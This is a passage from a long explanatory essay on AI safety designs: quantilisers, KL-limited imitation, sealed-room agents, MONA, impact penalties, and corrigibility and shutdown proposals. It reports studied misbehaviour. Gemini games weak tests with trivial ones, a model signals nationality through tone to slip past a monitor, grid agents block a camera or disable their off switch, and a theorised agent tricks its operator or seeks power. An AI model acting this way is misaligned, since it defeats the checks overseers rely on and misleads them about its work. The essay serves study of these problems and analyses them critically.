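A quantiliser's safety bound can also weaken over many steps. If a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 makes a fresh choice at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of ten choices can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Choosing a whole policy at the start limits the factor to 10, but the system then has to compare complete policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a policy, so the computation need not be much harder than ordinary planning.

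### When trusted plans almost never succeed

A pivotal task is a problem for a quantiliser because people's ordinary plans don't work. Let *s* be the chance that a plan drawn from the trusted distribution succeeds, and *c* the chance that it causes a catastrophe. The factor 1/*q* limits success as well as harm, so the quantiliser succeeds with probability at most *s*/*q*. To have even a 50% chance of success, it needs *q* ≤ 2*s*. The guaranteed upper bound on its chance of causing a catastrophe, *c*/*q*, is then at least *c*/(2*s*). To bring this bound down to 1%, trusted plans must succeed at least fifty times as often as they cause a catastrophe.

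Filling a cauldron easily meets this condition, but copying a strawberry cell by cell probably doesn't. Suppose one in a billion of the procedures biologists might try would work, and one in a billion would cause a catastrophe. A quantiliser selective enough to succeed half the time could also cause a catastrophe half the time, even though picking one of these procedures at random seems extremely safe.

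This is a worst case, because it assumes that the catastrophic plans all rank near the top. If they score no better than other plans, the quantiliser will choose them no more often than people do. But designers can't assume that they score no better, because a plan powerful enough to achieve something pivotal may well be more dangerous than an ordinary one. *Embedded Agency* describes the quantiliser's setting as a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance, but the risk also rises until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Dividing the job into steps that people often get right would allow a larger *q* at each step, but the factors multiply over the whole job, as in any sequence of choices.

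### Staying close to a learned imitator

Nobody has a list of everything a trusted person might do and how likely each action is, so in practice developers would train a model to imitate people and use that as the trusted distribution. Developers of leading language models were already doing something similar in 2024. They trained a base model to predict text, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers while penalising it for moving too far from the base model.

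They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β, this is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

The divergence is large if the new policy often does things that the base policy would rarely do, and infinite if it ever does something that the base policy never would. A quantiliser's divergence from its trusted distribution is at most log(1/*q*), so the two methods are closely related.

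In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of limit can fail when the base policy is only a learned imitation of a trusted person. The imitator learns from only some of the person's behaviour, which isn't enough to rule out an action the person would never take. It therefore has to give that action a small probability, which an optimiser can exploit. As a result, a policy may stay close to the imitator while being infinitely far from the person.

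The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. The proof pairs each program with a variant that acts the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever scores highest. Until that event, both programs fit the data equally well, so only the variant's extra length lowers its weight. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the variant keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, or about one part in a billion. An optimiser can therefore wait for the event and then follow the variant, with a total divergence of at most 30 bits, however long it goes on.

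The extra instructions can be short because "maximise the total reward" is a short program, even if carrying it out is very difficult. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

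The result also makes the strawberry calculation worse. Biologists might never choose to seize a data centre, in which case the true probability of that action under the trusted distribution is zero. But if the imitator assigns it a probability of one in a billion, a quantiliser selective enough to copy the strawberry could raise that to one in two.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and an agent built on another copy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited how far the agent could diverge from the base model over the whole conversation, to either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The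 agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remainder. With a limit of 10, the agent moved partway towards the same behaviour.

A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the base model. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment shows an optimiser steering an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour, but a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. The theorem also requires the behaviour to be simple because it maximises the reward, which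 wasn't why the silence was simple, and it applies to an imitator that nobody could build.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers every reasonably plausible model of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the true model is among them, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, and it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues expect such a system to be "decently-superhuman" at best, since it avoids catastrophe by avoiding radically inhuman behaviour.

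### Counting only what happens in the room

Another approach is to limit the time over which results count, without limiting how hard the system optimises. The broom's 1 pm deadline isn't enough, because the broom can act on the whole world before then. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a deadline with a sealed room. The agent runs on a computer in the room and exchanges text with a human operator there, who also gives it rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

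The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It cannot gain power outside until the door opens, and by then that episode's rewards are fixed. So even if it knew exactly how to take over the world, doing so would not increase its reward.

But the agent has to learn how its world works, and it might get this wrong. The reward that the operator types is normally the same as the number that the computer stores, so the agent's experience fits both the theory that the typed reward matters and the theory that the stored number does. If the agent comes to believe the second theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. To prevent this, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter have the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Keeping track of the room alone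 should take less memory than keeping track of the world outside as well.

They prove that with a severe enough memory penalty, the agent will, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, eventually settle on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among those the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true one.
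- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room during an episode.

The memory assumption is the most unusual. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter found some support for its general idea on a public leaderboard, where successful programs that dealt with larger environments used more memory. The theorem also shows only that the agent eventually becomes safe, without giving a date. Cohen and his colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Another theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. But the algorithm would have to simulate the whole world, along with many alternatives, so nobody can run it.

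Such an agent could contribute to a pivotal task only by giving advice. It earns reward for convincing the operator, and correct answers help only as far as the operator can recognise them. A design for a strawberry-making machine might therefore contain a dangerous mistake, because the agent would have no reason to remove one that the operator wouldn't notice. It would also have no reason to plant one to gain power later. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter suggest asking for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode, and regard deception in this setting as a fault that people can fix by trial and error. That seems reasonable for advice that people can test safely, but less so for a machine that could cause a disaster the first time anyone builds it.

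### Rewarding one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried a more practical way of limiting how far ahead training looks. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, explain, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for actions that pay off much later. This can teach it "multi-step reward hacks", in which an early step sets up a later one to score well for the wrong reasons. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on its own immediate reward, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

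- Ordinary training: maximise *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …
- MONA: maximise *r*₁ + approval₁, then separately *r*₂ + approval₂, and so on.

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because the overseer could see why each step would help. Training gives it no incentive to learn setup steps whose payoff the overseer didn't foresee.

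Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but the code did poorly on better tests that Gemini hadn't seen. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

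In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance stayed about the same, and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

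The last environment was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could push both in and collect the reward twice, but agents with a one-step horizon didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job, but often some horizon was still long enough to do it and too short to learn to block the camera.

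The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model soon learned to signal the nationality to that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. If the overseer waits to see the full results and then approves whatever worked, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which returns to the box-pushing environment, treats how much approval can depend on outcomes as an open question.

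MONA also can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The designers therefore have to make each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. The method removes only one incentive to plan ahead, and a system might still do so because of long-term aims it acquired elsewhere in its training.

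### What weaker optimisation costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that satisficers and quantilisers would lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because they weaken all of a system's planning and execution, including the parts that were never dangerous. It considers MONA more promising, because MONA restricts long plans without weakening the system's performance within each step. It also notes that most other ways of limiting optimisation were untested in leading AI systems. In Carey's small experiments, quantilisers seldom did better than imitation, which is consistent with that judgement of quantilisers, but the experiments don't measure how much performance a modern system would lose.

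A drawback of MONA is that it may keep a system from finding good strategies that its overseers don't recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They developed MONA for much more capable systems and advise against using it on those of 2025, whose cheating people could still usually detect and correct.

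These drawbacks matter more to a company selling a general assistant than to the makers of a pivotal tool, who in Dai's account have a large enough lead to accept a weaker system. But the tool still has to be strong enough for its job. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could produce superhuman systems, since people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. MONA could work for the strawberry task if the biologists overseeing it can see why each step towards building a living cell is useful. If the only workable procedure depends on steps that look pointless to them, they will have to either reward results they don't understand or abandon the task.

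## Can the system be told to avoid side effects and accept correction?

A goal with a clear stopping point can still allow harm along the way, such as a flooded workshop. Designers therefore usually want to tell the system to change little else and to let people stop or correct it. If both instructions worked, mistakes in the rest of the goal would do little harm.

### The world with and without the AI

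The first clause relies on the hope, which Yudkowsky shared, that a system can avoid needless effects without knowing which ones people mind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave this idea a general form:

*U* = *u* − μ*R*

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the penalty's weight. The task score has an upper limit, so the system can't make up for a huge penalty by doing the task extremely well.

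To define *R*, they compare two possible worlds. In one, a signal travels down a wire and switches the AI on (call this *X*). In the other, some random disturbance blocks the signal and the AI stays off (¬*X*). The atoms will differ everywhere in the long run, so the comparison has to ignore most details. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing each world by the answers to billions of varied questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices in Shanghai. If *V* is one complete set of answers, the penalty could be

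*R* = max*ᵥ* |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|

The AI only estimates how being switched on changes the probabilities of all these things, so nobody has to measure them. A system that tried to take over the world would predictably disturb some of them. Unpredictable effects hardly count. If the AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and that voter then decides a very close election, the effect is enormous, but the AI could not have predicted it.

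Someone still has to choose the questions used to measure impact. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) relay an example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the penalty is based on how much mass moves, killing every human is trivial by comparison. A useful measure therefore needs some information about what people care about, as Kosoy and Wentworth argued.

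Naiff and Goel still expect impact to be easier to learn than values. People who disagree about whether a change is good often agree that it is big. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. A cautious designer could also count a change as big if anyone thinks it is, since overestimating impact makes the system less useful but not more dangerous.

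### Keeping options open

Later proposals measure how a change affects what remains possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of its world to another. If the quickest route from *x* to *y* takes *N* steps, the reachability of *y* from *x* is

reach(*x*, *y*) = E[γ*ᴺ*]

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count as less reachable. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states *s* in the set *S*, compared with some baseline state *b*:

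penalty = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(reach(*b*, *s*) − reach(now, *s*), 0)

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals, in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to score on that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and pursued the goal from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing and *r* for the task reward, the agent maximises

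*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

The number λ plays the same role as μ. Breaking a vase spoils every goal that involves the vase, so it will probably lower the agent's score on some randomly chosen goals as well as on the goal people had in mind but never wrote down.

In a small example, a robot works in a room of three squares by three, with a crate on the middle square covering a drain. The robot earns a reward of 1 for uncovering the drain, and it can push the crate but not pull it. While the crate is in the middle, it could still end up on any of the nine squares. One push puts it against a wall, where the robot can only slide it into one of two corners, so three squares remain possible. A second push, into a corner, leaves only that square.

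A penalty for making the starting state unreachable is the same for both outcomes, because the crate can never return to the middle from either. Relative reachability, ignoring distance, gives a penalty of 6/9 for the wall and 8/9 for the corner. For AUP, suppose there are nine auxiliary goals, one for parking the crate on each square. The first push makes six of them unachievable, for a penalty of 6λ/9. The second push removes two of the remaining three, which adds a penalty of 2λ/3 and earns no further reward. The robot pushes once and stops if λ = 0.5, but leaves the drain covered if λ is above 1.5.

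In experiments on a similar puzzle, taking the shortest route to a goal meant pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the relative reachability and AUP penalties took the longer, safer route, while agents penalised only for losing the ability to return to the starting state did not. Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in small grids like these.

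*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a much harder test in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a careless agent can set off chaos. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and the researchers separately measured the damage to green patterns it had not been told to protect. They used just one auxiliary goal, generated automatically from random exploration. Compared with the same learning method without a penalty, AUP agents did 28% as much damage on an easy building task and 39% as much on one with randomly appearing cells, and they earned more reward on both. On a building task with more green cells, they did 63% as much damage but earned less reward. On a removal task, they still did three quarters as much damage.

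A cruder penalty for changing any cell protected the green patterns better on two of the tasks, but agents trained with it earned less reward, and usually earned none where new cells kept appearing. Making the AUP penalty too strong had a similar result, because the agents eventually stopped moving. These experiments suggest that an agent can avoid damage it wasn't told to avoid, but they don't test whether a much more capable agent would find ways around the penalty.

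*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language models that use software tools after training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and counted actions the user hadn't authorised, such as writing to the wrong recipient. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%. The benchmark checks whether the user authorised an action rather than how much the action changed, so an authorised action can have a large effect and still pass. This avoids the need for a general measure of impact, but someone has to decide what the user authorised in each task.

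### Compared with what?

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is the world as it was when the agent started. But other people and natural processes change the world too, so the agent has a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant while a dish travels towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the original state can't be restored, so the robot takes it off the belt. Arbital describes the extreme version, in which an AI freezes everything within reach to minimise change.

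Comparing outcomes with the world in which the agent never acted removes this incentive but creates another, which is to undo the task once it has been rewarded. Suppose a robot earns its reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as an effect of the robot's actions at every later step. The robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A more powerful system might cure a patient and then make sure she dies on the day she would have died without the cure.

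Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The rescue costs the robot something once, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the baseline. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to imagine doing nothing for several further steps in each case. Their results in five small grids show how much these choices matter:

| | Leaves the crate out of the corner | Avoids a pacing person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block a passing pallet |
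|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, compared with skipping one action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

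The version that passed all five has problems elsewhere. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so a harmful action may look no worse than the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

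They recommend returning to a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted. They also define the sushi problem formally, saying that an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy would score better than the default one. Their penalty depends on whether the agent could still complete possible later tasks, but counts only tasks that would have been possible by default. They prove that this penalty creates no incentive to interfere in worlds where nothing happens by chance.

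But under this baseline an agent has a reason to undo its effects, which is useful when it closes a door it opened but harmful when it breaks the vase it has just rescued. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise that encourages the agent to undo recent effects but not old ones. But the age of an effect doesn't determine whether the agent should undo it. Saving the vase was the purpose of the job and opening the door wasn't, so the agent needs to know the purpose to tell which effect to undo.

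Another weakness of AUP is that it measures what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's argument that an agent could build a second, far more powerful agent outside its control while its own abilities stay about the same. The agent might also persuade a person to act for it. Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of questions are less vulnerable to this workaround because they concern the world rather than the agent. However, the AI has to answer them using its own model of the world, so it could lower the penalty by coming to believe that its actions have little effect.

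In the comments on Arbital, Christiano suggested having people reject plans with huge side effects and letting the system learn from their decisions, rather than designing such a measure by hand. He thought that how hard this would be was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that a learned concept might pass every test that resembled its training and fail only when the stakes were highest. The success of language models doesn't remove this worry, since a pivotal task would differ greatly from anything people had rated before.

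### When the task is supposed to change the world

The biggest problem with a low-impact clause is that a pivotal task, by definition, changes a great deal. The strawberry test doesn't reveal this problem because putting two strawberries on a plate changes almost nothing. If fifty simulated researchers solve alignment in a day, most of the answers to those billions of questions will eventually be different, so a penalty strong enough to prevent a catastrophe will probably also prevent the system from doing the task.

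One could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first setting at which it acts might already be dangerous. There may be no setting at which it can act safely, because even the news that an AI had done something could affect politics, the economy and later AI research. The AI would then have to either do nothing or have a large impact.

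They also consider exempting the AI's message to its users from the penalty. The penalty still discourages the AI from affecting the world in any other way, but the message can be as dangerous as before. A safer version exempts an outcome that could easily have happened without the AI. Suppose the AI picks one of a thousand shares, or a random process picks one if the AI is off. The users later announce whether the chosen share did best. The penalty compares only worlds where they announce that it did, so the AI can make that result much more likely, but has to leave the world looking as it would if a random pick had happened to do best. This method has the same limit as a quantiliser, because a pivotal task would hardly ever succeed by luck.

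Their most ingenious idea uses two AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a large effect. So the designers build Alice to output the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob to output the vertical one. Alice's decision function counts only the unlikely worlds in which Bob failed to switch on. In those worlds the laser misses whatever Alice does, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so both give correct answers and the laser hits the asteroid. Neither has a reason to escape or to hide something dangerous in its number, because that would have a large impact even with the other AI off.

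This works because the people already know what they want to do and lack only two numbers. Neither AI's penalty covers the case in which both are on, so the designers have to be sure in advance that the combination is safe. The AIs must also never find out about each other. Armstrong and Levinstein say two robots that could see each other working would behave unpredictably, since each would have to explain away what it saw. Developing brain simulation would take years of experiments, and it is hard to imagine dividing that work into two halves that are each harmless alone and give neither AI evidence of the other.

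The remaining option is to list the effects that the penalty should ignore. Suppose the task is "burn all GPUs", and the designers exempt "the chips stop working". Hospitals would also lose their scanners' software, and companies would go bankrupt. If these consequences count towards the penalty, the system has an incentive not to start, or to offset them in some way nobody wanted. If the designers exempt everything that follows from destroying the chips, they exempt the worst harms as well. They therefore have to specify which consequences are acceptable, which is the problem the low-impact clause was supposed to avoid.

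The clause is still useful for the parts of a job that shouldn't affect much, such as work inside a laboratory. But it can't specify which lasting changes a pivotal task should make.

### A button worth neither too much nor too little

Any list of exceptions may contain mistakes, so people will want to be able to stop the system partway. Switching off the AI may not be enough. In Arbital's example, if the AI was building microscopic machines, they have to stop too. Arbital suggests calling a plan "abortable" if the system can quickly turn it into a low-impact plan at any time. This depends on having a good measure of impact.

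The system must also be willing to stop. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their requirements, as Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them, are that the agent:

- shuts down when somebody presses the button;
- doesn't stop people from pressing it;
- doesn't press it, or cause anyone else to press it;
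- builds only agents that also respect shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

An ordinary maximiser fails because it gives shutdown a value like everything else. Suppose it expects to score 0.9 on the strawberry task if nobody presses the button. If shutting down scores 0, the agent has a reason to disable the button. If shutting down scores 1, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing it. The designers could try to make the two outcomes exactly equal. Let *T* be the score for the task and *S* the score for shutting down properly:

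- If nobody presses the button, *U* = *T*.
- If somebody does, *U* = *S* + E[*T* | no press] − E[*S* | press].

The added terms compensate the agent, on average, for losing the chance to finish. Its expected utility is then E[*T* | no press], however likely a press is, so it gains nothing from making a press more or less likely. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes this as a general way to make an agent indifferent to being switched off.

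But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If a plan that happens to cut the button's wire raises the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.901, the agent will choose that plan. It can also build helpers that have no button. And it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to leave its work in a safe state in case somebody does. A small error in calculating the compensation would also give the agent a reason to seek shutdown or avoid it.

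*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents an agent that was corrigible in several simulated toy universes. It proves that a version of this agent is corrigible in a broad range of universes, if those universes meet a condition about the agent preserving its own reward function.

*The Off-Switch Game* instead models a robot that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth 10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for a person who knows the true value and will stop a bad action, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 6 on average. So it has an incentive to leave the switch with the person. This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable, and a robot that is confident but wrong has no reason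 to wait.

Impact penalties can help a little. If an agent would otherwise be shut down, avoiding shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve on almost every auxiliary goal. AUP penalises this because it counts gains as well as losses. The version that counts only losses does not, so its agent disabled the off switch in Turner and colleagues' grid. The version without a model of the future also failed, because it measured effects only one step ahead. In their example, where an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, this makes the penalty for disabling the switch only 1 instead of about 250.

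### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever one then offers an extra pound. But someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law may still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a pound to its offer. Similarly, a small error or reward won't give such an agent a preference about when it is shut down.

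Thornley's agent does have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. To choose under uncertainty, it compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time, and rejects an option that is worse for some of these times and better for none. Suppose an agent growing strawberries could tamper with its button, at the cost of one strawberry:

| | Leave the button alone | Tamper with it |
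|---|---|---|
| Strawberries if shutdown comes at 10 am | 20 | 19 |
| Strawberries if shutdown comes at noon | 100 | 99 |
| Chance of running until noon | 50% | 99% |
| Average number of strawberries | 60 | 98.2 |

A maximiser decides by the last row, so it tampers with the button. Thornley's agent compares 20 with 19 and 100 with 99, so it leaves the button alone. Unlike the agent that plans as if nobody will press the button, it also tries to do well before an early shutdown.

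The argument depends on tampering making the agent do at least slightly worse at its task. If tampering made no difference to the task, the agent might or might not do it. If cutting a wire improved the harvest no matter when shutdown came, the agent would cut it. Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown will nearly always use up some time or resources, which is plausible for deliberate resistance but less so for accidents. The proposal also covers only shutdown. An agent could accept being switched off and still mislead its operators about its work or resist changes to its goal.

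Developers would also have to train such preferences into a system. Thornley and colleagues tried this in small grid worlds, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. The agents learned to vary how long they ran while still pursuing their goal well for each length. Ordinary training can therefore produce the pattern in simple agents, but a grid world gives an agent little opportunity to discover reasons to keep running.

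### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi gives the agent preferences about shutdown and places them above the task. In each round of a game, the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, act without asking, or switch itself off. It receives five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
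3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: a version of the AUP penalty for an agent that can't see the whole state of its world.
5. *The task*: a score between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure higher in the list. Take *B* = 1, and suppose the mildest irreversible step scores −0.5 for caution. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. A lie moves truthfulness, which has a weight of 6, from +1 to −1. This lowers the total by 12 points, while the lie could gain at most 5 for caution and 2 for the task. An irreversible step loses at least 2.5 points for caution and could gain at most 2 for the task.

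For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and only then pursues the task. Small errors in the agent's scores or planning raise the chance of failure only in proportion to their size. If the overseer also reliably stops actions that look harmful, and switching off is harmless, the agent does people no harm on average. This needs a separate proof because a perfectly corrigible agent can still do harm if its overseer approves the wrong things.

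Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, including agents that build copies with the same five scores. Here the assumptions are much more demanding. The agent discounts each later round by a further factor of γ. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights. The smallest margin is always less than α₄, while the weights in the bracket add up to more than 4.5 times α₄. So γ has to be below 1/10, whatever weights the designers choose, and with the weights above it has to be below 1/100. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that can't raise the limit, because larger weights also increase the sum.

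The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds, although it is proportional to the agent's errors, as Nayebi emphasises. It multiplies those errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. With γ below 1/10, ten rounds multiply them by more than a billion. The errors must also be small in every possible situation, not just on average, and rare situations are the hardest to learn about. A separate guarantee covers the gradual loss of human control, which the model measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent never breaks a rule, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of this loss passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%.

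A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* raised the related objection that an agent with strictly ranked goals, looking far ahead, would almost always find some tiny effect on its first priority and so would never consider the others. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores test the present step, and only the task involves long-term planning. For instance, the agent satisfies deference by waiting. The reader agreed that this would work, but thought it would be hard to make a real AI so short-sighted about those scores. An agent that applied them one step at a time wouldn't need the strict limit on γ, though the many-round theorem describes an agent that maximises a discounted sum.

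The ranking also brings back the conflict between low impact and a pivotal task. The agent puts caution above the task, so it would propose a harmless, useless action over a pivotal one, even if its overseer would approve the pivotal one. The designers could choose auxiliary goals that the intended change doesn't affect, but they would then be listing exceptions again. Nayebi's agent is therefore much better suited to a limited task like making strawberries than to a pivotal one like ending the acute risk period.

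All of these theorems assume that the five scores stay as the designers wrote them. If somebody might have altered the agent, people would want to check whether it is still corrigible, but Nayebi proves that no algorithm can do this for every possible agent and environment. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that runs it and does something forbidden only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could check every such agent could also tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. People may still be able to verify a particular agent, especially one they designed to be easy to verify.

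Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps, and recommends repeating such checks regularly. The method relies on random sampling, which can easily miss a violation that occurs once in a billion runs, and it doesn't cover any step after the last one checked. The second limitation matters less for a bounded task. If the strawberry agent and everything it has built really stop at noon, its operators only have to check what happens before then.

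## Would a system capable of the task keep to it?

All these designs assume that the system pursues the goal its designers gave it. Even if somebody wrote the strawberry order perfectly, including the part about doing nothing else, the system might not adopt that goal, and might then not confine itself to the task. Researchers at MIRI thought the reasoning needed for a very hard job makes such failures likely.

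The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a standard version of this argument, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, offered one as a personal attempt rather than MIRI's official view. It concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people can. Three of its claims matter most for a limited task:

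- By default, such systems will be goal-directed, choosing outputs that competently steer the world towards particular states.
- For most goals, a system that understands its situation will do better if it survives and gains power and resources, and people are a potential threat to all of these.
- Removing these incentives from a system strong enough for a pivotal task will probably take breakthroughs that nobody has made.

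### From hard problems to dangerous plans

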